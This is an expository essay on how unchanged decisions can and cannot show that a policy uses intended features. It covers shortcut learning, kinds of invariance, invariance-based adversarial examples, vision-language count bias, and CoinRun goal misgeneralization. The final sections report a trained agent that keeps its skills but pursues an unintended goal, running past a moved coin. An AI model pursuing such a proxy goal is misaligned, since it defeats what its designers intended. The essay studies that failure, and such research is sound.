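# When an unchanged decision shows that a policy uses the right features

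## What an unchanged decision can and cannot show

A policy is a rule that maps what an AI system observes to what it does. A game-playing agent maps a screen to a button press, and a chatbot maps a prompt to a reply. Most policies today are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules down. Engineers adjust a network until it acts well on many examples, and only afterwards try to find out which features of the input it uses. One common way is to change something in the input and see whether the action changes. If the action stays the same, the policy shows decision invariance under that change.

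An unchanged action can mean that the policy relies on the features its designers intended. But it can also mean that the policy relies on some other property that the change did not affect, or that it does not respond to the input at all.

A warehouse robot puts parcels labelled "north" in the left bin and parcels labelled "south" in the right. In training, every north parcel is red and every south parcel is blue. The label is the intended feature, the property that the designers want to determine the action. The parcel's colour and the paint on the warehouse wall are nuisance features, which should make no difference. A robot that sorts by colour makes no mistakes in training, but it takes a shortcut, which means that it relies on a nuisance feature that goes together with the intended feature in the training data but may not elsewhere. When a customer sends a blue parcel north, the robot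 puts it in the wrong bin.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut learning" for a set of failures that different fields had described separately, such as "dataset bias" in machine learning and "unintended cue learning" in animal psychology. In one of its examples, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats see colour poorly. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

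Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did equally well on new pictures of the same sort, but when the stars and moons moved to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the shapes' locations. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules get the same score on test pictures from the training distribution, however many are used. The location rule fails when the shapes are moved, and the pixel count would fail if their sizes were randomised. The network's design also matters. This one was fully connected, and Geirhos and colleagues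 note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned the location rule.

They concede that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing about the parcels makes the label the right feature and the colour the wrong one. The colour-sorting robot would be right for a depot that colour-codes its parcels on purpose. So we can claim that a policy uses the right features only if somebody has said which features those are.

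Shortcut learning still has no settled formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out, and the choice can matter. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) define it for robots that act on camera images and a verbal instruction. In their definition, T is the instructed task, U is the visual information needed to carry it out, and Z is an irrelevant visual cue. T and Z are statistically dependent in training. The intended policy chooses its action from U and T, while a shortcut policy chooses from U and Z and is "comparatively invariant" to T. The colour-sorting robot fits this description exactly, with the label in place of the instruction.

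*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the right answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none in deployment. The label on a parcel already determines the right bin, so colour adds no information in either setting and does not fit this definition. The definition therefore excludes perfect substitutes for the intended feature, even though ordinary accuracy tests are worst at detecting them. The broader usage, which includes such substitutes, is better for testing policies. It also includes goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

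### Three things called invariance

The word "invariance" causes a good deal of confusion of its own, because researchers use it for properties that can come apart.

The most direct one concerns a counterfactual pair: two inputs that differ only in one chosen feature and its consequences. (If the parcel turns blue, so does its reflection on the conveyor belt.) Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the input that would have arisen had the nuisance feature taken the value z, with everything else held fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

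f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases of probability zero. They call this an "example-wise" notion. It is about what happens to this parcel when somebody repaints it, and averages over many parcels cannot establish it. Imagine a useless robot that sends a parcel left if it is red and weighs an even number of grams, or blue and weighs an odd number. If odd and even weights are equally common, half the red parcels go left and half the blue ones do too, whatever their labels. The action is statistically independent of colour, and yet repainting any single parcel reverses its fate. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) establishes the general point: counterfactual invariance implies certain conditional independences in the data, but those independences put no bound on how far a predictor is from being counterfactually invariant.

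Another usage of "invariant" compares environments, meaning settings or data sources among which some correlations may differ. It applies to a representation, a function φ that extracts features from the input. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) defines φ as invariant over a set of environments if some single predictor w, applied to φ's output, is optimal in every one of them. Invariant risk minimization is a training method meant to find such features. The definition does not involve changing an individual input. Suppose the company runs two warehouses and both use red for north and blue for south. Colour is then an invariant feature over the two, since the same colour rule is optimal in each, but the robot that uses it fails the repainting test on every parcel.

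In a third usage, the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer, stay the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) showed that one can change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's activations. If the action depends on the input only through those activations, it cannot change either. But the action can stay the same even when the activations change. For example, a robot may register the colour of every parcel internally, perhaps because it also keeps an inventory, and still sort by label alone. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) similarly distinguishes training methods that impose invariance on an intermediate representation from its own method, which imposes it on the predictions.

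A policy can be invariant without being competent. A robot that always goes left can represent every parcel by the same constant. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, note that a constant satisfies counterfactual invariance by throwing all the information away, so they look for the invariant representation that keeps the most predictive power. The same constant can fail the comparison between environments. If one warehouse handles mostly north parcels and the other mostly south ones, the best fixed guess is left in one and right in the other, so no single predictor based on that constant is optimal in both. Wang and Veitch examined five families of training methods, each with its own notion of invariance, and found that these notions often contradict one another. None of the methods consistently beat ordinary training on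 realistic benchmarks.

For a decision, the counterfactual sense is the one that matters most directly, and "invariance" without further qualification will mean that.

### What can happen when a feature changes

An invariance test changes only a nuisance feature and checks that the policy's action stays the same. A sensitivity test changes an intended feature so that the correct action changes, and checks that the policy's action changes to match.

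| | Action stays the same | Action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance feature changes | Correct, but an unresponsive policy does the same | The policy relies on a nuisance feature |
| Intended feature changes, and with it the correct action | The policy misses something it should notice | Correct, if the new action is the right one |

Both kinds of error have names in the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) distinguishes "perturbation-based" examples, where the prediction changes but the true label doesn't, from "invariance-based" examples, where the true label changes but the prediction doesn't. Perturbation-based examples have been much more common. A researcher who guards only against them rewards policies for keeping their decisions unchanged.

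Software for testing language models has long offered both kinds of check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Its invariance tests made changes that should not matter, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline, and Google's system changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. Its directional tests made changes with a known effect. Adding a phrase like "You are lame" should not make the score more positive, but Google's system raised it by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. A system that returned the same score for every text would pass both of these tests, because an unchanged score is not more positive. A test that requires a particular new answer would catch such a system, and the paper includes tests of that kind too.

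In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) systematically tested whether models change their answers when the correct answer changes. Experts slightly edited items from ten language datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. A model counts as consistent on an item only if it gets every version right. Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because an adversarial edit leaves the correct answer unchanged.

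The lower row of the table applies only when a change in the intended feature also changes the correct action, which is not always the case. If parcels for "north" and "north-east" both go in the left bin, a robot that does the same thing with both has made no error, even though the labels differ. Theorists of reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, group situations in a similar way, which *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) traces to 2006 work by Li and colleagues. One grouping, called π\*-irrelevance, puts states together if they share an optimal action. A finer one, Q\*-irrelevance, also requires the optimal values of the actions to agree. For example, a "fragile" sticker might make a wrong delivery worse without changing the right bin. Parcels with and without the sticker would then be grouped together under π\*-irrelevance but not under Q\*-irrelevance.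 π\*-irrelevance is the appropriate grouping for a test based only on actions, because such a test can reasonably require sensitivity only where the correct action differs.

### What a test of the parcel robot is worth

Suppose an inspector has three hypotheses about the robot: it reads the label, it reads the colour, or it always goes left. The training record would rule out the third, since a robot that always goes left gets every south parcel wrong. But the third hypothesis represents policies that have stopped responding to their input, which do occur in practice. When Veitch and colleagues penalised a text classifier too heavily for depending on a nuisance feature, it gave the same answer to every input.

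The inspector gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/3 and begins with a red parcel labelled north, which all three policies send left. Then the inspector changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Label reader | Colour reader | Always left | Probabilities if the robot goes left | Probabilities if it goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wall paint | left | left | left | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | cannot happen |
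| Parcel blue, label still north | left | right | left | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Label south, parcel still red | right | left | left | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis's prior probability is multiplied by its likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis makes the observed result, and then divided by the sum of these products. If the parcel turns blue and the robot still goes left, the likelihoods are 1, 0 and 1. The products are 1/3, 0 and 1/3, their sum is 2/3, and the new probabilities are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The inspector has ruled out the colour reader but has learned nothing about whether the robot reads labels or always goes left.

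Every hypothesis on the list makes it certain that the robot's decision will stay the same when the walls are repainted. Each likelihood is therefore 1, and the result leaves the probability of every hypothesis unchanged, however many times the test is repeated. Hawthorne explains in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that evidence supports one hypothesis over another when it is more likely under the first, so a result that is certain under all of them favors none. This conclusion depends on which hypotheses are on the list. If the robot had trained in a green room for north parcels and a grey room for south parcels, "it goes by the wall" would belong on the list, and the wall paint test would be worth running.

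We can also calculate how informative a test is likely to be before running it. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) uses the expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the result will reduce uncertainty, measured as entropy. Three equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The wall paint test has an expected gain of 0. The colour test leaves two hypotheses with probability 2/3 (1 bit of uncertainty) and one with probability 1/3 (no uncertainty), so its expected gain is log₂ 3 − 2/3, or about 0.92 bits. The label test has the same expected gain. Together, the colour and label tests have an expected gain of the full 1.58 bits, because each policy gives a different pair of results. The crossed evaluation by Gerigk and colleagues has this structure, since it pairs each instruction with the visual cue that belonged to the other instruction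 in training.

Real robots also make mistakes. If this one follows its rule 95% of the time and otherwise picks the other bin, no single trial can rule out a hypothesis. After it sends the blue north parcel left and the red south parcel right, the weights are 0.95 × 0.95 for the label reader, 0.95 × 0.05 for the always-left policy and 0.05 × 0.05 for the colour reader. Their probabilities are then about 94.8%, 5.0% and 0.3%. Repeating the label test would soon separate the label reader from the always-left policy, but repeating the colour test never would.

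The weak point of the calculation is its list of hypotheses. Suppose a robot goes right only if the parcel is blue and the label reads south. It makes no errors in training and, like the always-left robot, sends both crossed parcels left. Only an ordinary blue south parcel distinguishes the two robots. Changing either feature of a red north parcel leaves this robot's decision unchanged, but changing either feature of a blue south parcel alters it. Another robot, which checks only whether the label begins with N, also passes every test so far, but it will fail if the company opens a southern depot called Newport. Gardner and colleagues say their own contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". The sets can reveal that a model is wrong near a given example but cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every nearby input. In Bayesian terms, a passed test raises the probability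 of the intended policy only by lowering the probability of rivals that would have failed it.

### Changes that stay below the threshold

Many policies compute a probability or score for each action and take the highest. Suppose the robot gives the left bin a probability of 0.9 and the right bin 0.1, and repainting the parcel changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The robot still chooses the left bin, so it passes an invariance test that records only the bin, although the new colour has brought it close to choosing the other one. The log odds have dropped from 2.20 to 0.20, and if other influences add up on that scale, any further shift of more than 0.20 in the same direction will flip the decision. If the robot instead chose at random according to these probabilities, its wrong choices would rise from about 10 in a hundred to about 45, but it would take many trials to detect the change.

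In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of the same problem in activation patching, a related kind of experiment in which researchers replace some of a network's activations with those from another input and measure how the output changes. Measures such as accuracy miss large effects that do not cross a threshold, and can attribute the whole change to a small effect that does. For exploratory work, they recommend measuring the difference between two answers' logits (their raw scores), which equals the log odds above when there are only two options.

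Reinforcement learning has a related idea, the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and its alternative. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that where this gap is large, an error in the estimated values is less likely to change the choice of action. Unchanged actions in these situations are therefore weak evidence that a nuisance feature has no influence, because even a considerable influence could leave the action unchanged.

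The obvious remedy is to record the probabilities along with the action. Veitch and colleagues report both how often a predicted label flips and how far the probabilities move. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) edits irrelevant cues in physics problems for language models. Its main measure is the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer across the edited versions of a problem, with flipped answers as a secondary check. This measure still needs a cut-off, which the paper sets in advance at 0.5 nats (natural-log units). The parcel robot's fall from 0.9 to 0.55 is a drop of 0.49 nats, just under that cut-off. The measure also counts only drops, so it misses a model that relies on a cue if editing that cue raises the probability of the correct answer.

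Continuous measures can also be more informative than a single flipped decision. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) computed the expected information gain of 933 possible experiments on how people sort objects into categories. The best would yield 0.08 nats per participant, compared with 0.03 for a well-known design by the psychologists Medin and Schaffer. Medin and Schaffer had looked for and found an object that two rival theories predicted people would put in different categories, but the predicted difference was small and the other objects did little to distinguish the theories. An experiment that added up modest differences over all the objects would have taught them more.

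### Near in pixels and near in meaning

Testers usually want to change an input only a little, but they can measure a change by how many pixels it alters or by how much it affects the task, and these measures can conflict. New wall paint may alter half the pixels in the robot's camera image without changing the task. A pen stroke that turns bay 3 into bay 8 on a parcel's label alters only a handful of pixels, but the parcel should now go to a different bay.

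*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) illustrates nearness in meaning with a room full of dirty dishes. Two views of the room can count as equivalent if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, whatever the wallpaper. For language, Gardner and colleagues gave up on a distance formula and had experts write inputs that are similar but meaningfully different. The test then depends on human judgement, which can be wrong. Image researchers routinely alter colours on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same, but Wang and Veitch point out that a bird of another colour may be another species. In that case the alteration has changed a feature the classifier is meant to use, and a classifier that keeps its answer passes the invariance test even though the answer is now wrong.

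A limit on pixel distance is easier to state and compute, which partly explains its popularity in robustness research. The risk is that a classifier may keep the same answer within the limit even when the correct answer changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows a handwritten 3 altered within the permitted distance so that people read it as a 5. A classifier trained for robustness can still answer "3".

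## Image classifiers whose answer stays the same when the object changes

If an image of a 3 is altered until people read it as a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" has missed a change that matters. Most research on adversarial examples has been about the opposite error, in which a change too faint for people to notice changes the classifier's answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, from 2018, treats the two errors as complementary and defines both by comparing the classifier with an oracle, which is whoever decides the correct answer (in practice, usually a person). A classifier is excessively sensitive when its answer changes but the oracle's doesn't, and excessively invariant when the oracle's answer changes but its own doesn't. An input constructed to cause the second error is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

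The same picture can be an example of both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Suppose people read it as a 5 and the classifier labels it a 3. It shows excessive sensitivity if the tester made it by altering a correctly classified 5, and excessive invariance if the tester started from a correctly classified 3. A search from one starting point can miss mistakes that a search from the other would find.

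Jacobsen demonstrates this with points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier decides which sphere a point is on by its distance from the centre, but it calculates that distance from only 490 of the 500 coordinates. Ignoring coordinates can make a point seem closer to the centre but never further away, so the classifier misclassifies some outer points as inner but never the reverse. On randomly drawn points it makes almost no errors. A tester who moves inner points around on their own sphere and looks for changed answers will find no fault. The fault appears when the tester moves an inner point to the larger sphere along the ignored coordinates and the answer stays "inner".

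### What cross-entropy leaves unrewarded

Engineers usually train classifiers by minimising cross-entropy, which for each training image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When that probability reaches 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01. If the network can reach that probability using one feature, learning to use others can barely reduce the loss further.

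The 2018 paper puts this in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its researchers built an invertible network, whose outputs together determine the input image exactly. They divided these outputs into the scores that decide the answer, z_s, and everything else, z_n. For an image x with label y,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

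Training with cross-entropy raises the first term on the right. With ten equally common digits, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If a single pixel identifies the digit in training, the scores can carry all 3.32 bits by depending on that pixel alone. The second term is then zero, and the digit's shape can be encoded in z_n without affecting the answer. The network could use the shape as well, but cross-entropy doesn't require it.

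To see what the scores left out, the researchers combined z_s from one image with z_n from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers found the same failure in an ordinary network by searching for pictures with matching scores.

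They also added the giveaway pixel to a dataset of handwritten digits. An ordinary network made no errors in training, but misread 73.8% of the digits once the pixel was removed. When background textures revealed the digit instead, shuffling the textures raised the error to 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. The researchers then added a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, and penalised the main network whenever those predictions were correct. In the invertible network, this cut the error from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. The remaining error in the pixel test shows that the network still relied heavily on the pixel.

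### Digits that people read differently and models do not

These experiments did not limit how much an image could change. Without a limit, invariance-based examples are trivial to find, because any 8 that a classifier mistakes for a 3 can count as an altered version of some correctly classified 3. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, from 2020, therefore looked for them within the small distances that robustness research uses. One of these distances is the number of pixels that change, and another is the largest change to any one pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

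The automated procedure took a test digit, say an 8, and found a training image of a different digit, say a 3, that was close to the 8 after being slightly rotated, shifted and resized. It then moved the pixels of the 8 towards the 3 as far as the limit allowed. In the version that limited the number of changed pixels, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and kept only the clusters that seemed necessary to make a 3. The procedure did not use the classifiers under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

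Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automated procedure succeeded on 55 of 100 digits when it measured alterations by the number of pixels changed, typically about 25. With a limit on the change to each pixel instead, it succeeded on 21 of 100 digits at a limit of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. The hand-made alterations succeeded 88% of the time at the 0.4 limit.

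The researchers tested several robust models, and an undefended network for comparison, on the automated images that people had relabelled. One of the robust models was trained adversarially, which means each training image was first altered in the most damaging way the limit allows. Two others, ABS and Binary-ABS, came from earlier work on robust digit recognition.

| Alteration | Undefended | Adversarially trained, limit 0.3 | ABS | Binary-ABS |
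|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80% | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% | 18% | 8% |

The percentages show how often each network agreed with people's new labels. They come from small sets of images (about 20 in the middle row), but the undefended network did best in every row. Jacobsen describes a simple way this can happen. A classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5, is very robust to small changes in brightness. But that first step also erases a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, which a person can see plainly.

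The most telling case is a model whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a wrong label. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, its labels matched people's in 60% of cases according to the paper's introduction, and 63% according to its results section. On the 50 hand-made images, they matched in 12%.

A classifier that never changed its answer would score about 63% on this set, because about 63 of the 100 images had not acquired a new label. The model's 60% is therefore not a partial success, and the model gave the original label to 96 of the 100 images. On the hand-made set, where people had relabelled 88% of the images, a classifier that never changed its answer would score about 12%. The proof is correct that the model's answer stays fixed, but the correct answer changes for the relabelled images.

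### How a fixed distance can select the wrong feature

Adversarial training pushes a classifier to give the same answer everywhere within some distance of each training image. A simplified version of a model in the 2020 paper shows how the choice of distance can determine which feature the classifier uses. Each picture consists of two numbers, a stroke and a background. The stroke is +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and its sign is by definition the correct answer. The background is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the class in 95% of the training pictures. An adversary may shift each number by up to a fixed limit, but the training label stays the same. The table gives each rule's accuracy against that label under the worst permitted shift.

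| Limit | Rule that reads the stroke | Rule that reads the background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 95% |

At a limit of 0.6, the adversary can push a stroke from +0.5 to −0.1. Training still requires the old answer, which a rule based on the stroke can no longer give. The background keeps its sign until the limit reaches 1, so training now favours a rule based on the background. That rule can give the wrong answer on every picture, because the adversary can flip the stroke, and with it the correct answer, wherever the rule was right and leave the other pictures unchanged.

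Ordinary test scores would hardly reveal the switch, since the background rule gets 95% of unaltered pictures right. Real datasets can hide it too. The standard digit images are centred and tidy, and may never include the in-between pictures on which a classifier that uses strokes would disagree with one that uses the background. They also contain features that survive large changes. The researchers mention the number of bright pixels, which helps to pick out the 8s in this dataset but is little help in recognising handwritten 8s in general. Counting white pixels could tell stars from moons in the same way.

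### Is robustness training at fault, or the distance?

The same table can also be used to defend robustness training. At a limit of 0.4, the stroke rule does best because the adversary cannot change the correct answer. Requiring a fixed answer is sound wherever the correct answer is also fixed. On this view, the 2020 results are evidence only against limits large enough to let the adversary move an image into another class.

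For real images, no single limit may be right. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by a distance of 19 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), and noise that people barely notice can change it by the same amount. A classifier with a limit below 19 may change its answer because of the noise, while one with a higher limit must give the same answer for the pineapple as for the goldfinch. The paper also proves that constructing a distance measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. This rules out a perfect measure, but it doesn't rule out finding a better one than the measure used here.

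There is some evidence that even cautious limits make classifiers too insensitive. Digit classifiers trained with a limit of 0.2 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did on images altered by 0.3 or more, so they were also insensitive to changes larger than those they had trained on. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training increased the models' agreement with people, but with large limits they still did worse than the undefended network.

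The standard limit on pixel changes turned out to be somewhat too wide for colour photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained what was then the most robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 examined those images, and the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of the 727, most of the human raters gave the same "wrong" answer as the classifier. The benchmark had counted these as failures of robustness although the classifier had responded much as people did. The team assumed that people would classify the remaining 7,371 images correctly. If some of them had come to look like something else, the benchmark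 counted the classifier's unchanged answer as a success.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) recounts a similar case in which a lecture audience saw a short list of classes and two images altered within the same limit. The audience misread the images just as the model had.

### Work since 2025

A smaller limit avoids most of this, but it also leaves more of the classifier's behaviour unconstrained. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. They used an image generator to search for pictures that one classifier would put in one class (say, lion) and another classifier in a different one (say, race car), then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. On the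 pictures generated to target it, each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while participants agreed with the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The average of the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because anyone who agrees with one classifier on such a picture disagrees with the other. The design still allowed one of the four to agree with people more often than the rest, as a classifier with human-like categories would have done, but none did. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are easier to interpret. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between one person and another, and the more robust ones were not measurably closer to people. Reznik and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of robustness in the technical sense. Adversarial training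 fixes answers only near natural photographs and doesn't directly specify where the boundaries between classes should lie beyond them.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) searches for large, obvious changes to an image that leave the classifier's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, the attacked classifier kept its original answer every time, with almost complete confidence, while a separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. A pilot with only five people also found a gap between their answers and the classifier's. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. The object in these images dissolves into coloured noise without becoming a different object, so the right response would be to decline to answer, which a standard classifier cannot do.

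Robustness training can make a network's invariances more sensible without making all of them correct. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studied how far images can change while a network's response stays the same. The altered images found for robustly trained networks were easier to interpret, on average, than those found for a standard network, and other robust networks still classified them well.

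A model's answer can also stay the same when the object changes, even without adversarial training. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models that answer questions about pictures, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five scored 100% on familiar pictures. When the team altered the pictures to change the correct count, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about 76% of the answers matched the familiar fact. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background partly prompted the familiar answer. These models date from the first half of 2025, and their scores don't show how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

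Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, looked inside smaller open models that fail in this way. One model with three billion parameters counted correctly in 138 of the original pictures. After the pictures were edited to change the correct count, it kept its old answer in 131 of those cases. In about half of the cases where this model gave the familiar count, a small classifier trained on its internal activations could recover the true count at some intermediate layer. In those cases, the network contained information about the true count, but that information had too little influence on the answer, much as the invertible network retained the digit's shape in its unused outputs.

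Zhou and colleagues also blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks step by step until no outlines were visible. On one benchmark, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those still counted as correct. These answers received the same marks as they had for the clear pictures, whether or not the model could still detect what the question was about.

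## The CoinRun agent that keeps running right when the coin moves

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per picture, an agent that plays a game makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and it can play skilfully while heading for the wrong place. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents play levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left of each level and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles and monsters in between. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 time steps.

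Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind, giving it only the pixels on the screen and 10 points for each coin. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the monsters and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses an agent like this, trained on levels where the coin never moved, to explain how an AI system can learn the wrong lesson from its training.

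### Why the unchanged route counts against the agent

Moving the coin is a sensitivity test because it changes the correct route. An agent that keeps to its old route fails the test. If Langosco and colleagues had changed only the scenery, the same run to the right would have counted in the agent's favour.

However, moving the coin doesn't change the correct action everywhere. When the coin lies on the way to the right-hand wall, the agent collects it just by running right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. More than half of the levels therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a policy uses the coin's position. The informative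 levels are those in which the agent has to stop or turn back. In one of these, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

The agent outperformed the script by 3.63 percentage points, too large a gap to be chance over so many levels. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent did better just because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. A fairer comparison keeps the agent's skills and removes only its view of the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible in their own replication, and the agent's reward, averaged over ten training runs, hardly changed.

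Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agent never trained with a misplaced coin missed it less often than this baseline. So the coin seems to have had some influence on that agent, though far too little to bring it to the coin reliably. "Ignores the coin" fairly describes what the agent usually did, but is slightly too strong as a claim about what the network had learned.

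### Moving right or going to the wall

The agent keeps running right when the coin is moved, which rules out "go to the coin" as a description of its policy, but at least two other descriptions still fit. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these by letting the character pass through the end wall.

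| Rule | Ordinary level | Coin moved | Character can pass through the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | reaches the coin | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Go to the wall | reaches the coin | runs on to the wall | stays at the wall or comes back to it |
| Move right | reaches the coin | runs on to the wall | carries on to the right |

The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. If we treat these as independent trials, the true rate is very probably above 97%.

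The result is surprising because another part of the same agent responded to the wall. The training method uses an "actor", which chooses the actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the character could pass through the wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the character did so, but the actor kept the character moving. Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop.

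### Defining goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting, from the more familiar failure in which it stops doing anything sensible. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the network to represent the goal internally or the agent to desire it.

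Armstrong and colleagues give the simplest formal version. Let R be the true reward, π the agent's policy, and π^R a policy that earns as much of R as possible. The agent shows goal misgeneralization if there is some other reward R′ such that

in the training environments, π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R,

in the new environments, π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ is not close to π^R.

For CoinRun, R rewards getting the coin and R′ rewards getting to the right-hand end.

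The definition in Langosco and colleagues' paper also includes a test of whether the policy is pursuing any goal at all. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions that the policy produces:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first line is the probability of τ if the policy were pursuing a reward R, averaged over possible rewards. The second averages over "devices" d, fixed rules for reacting to observations without any goal. The η terms are prior probabilities. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate goal.

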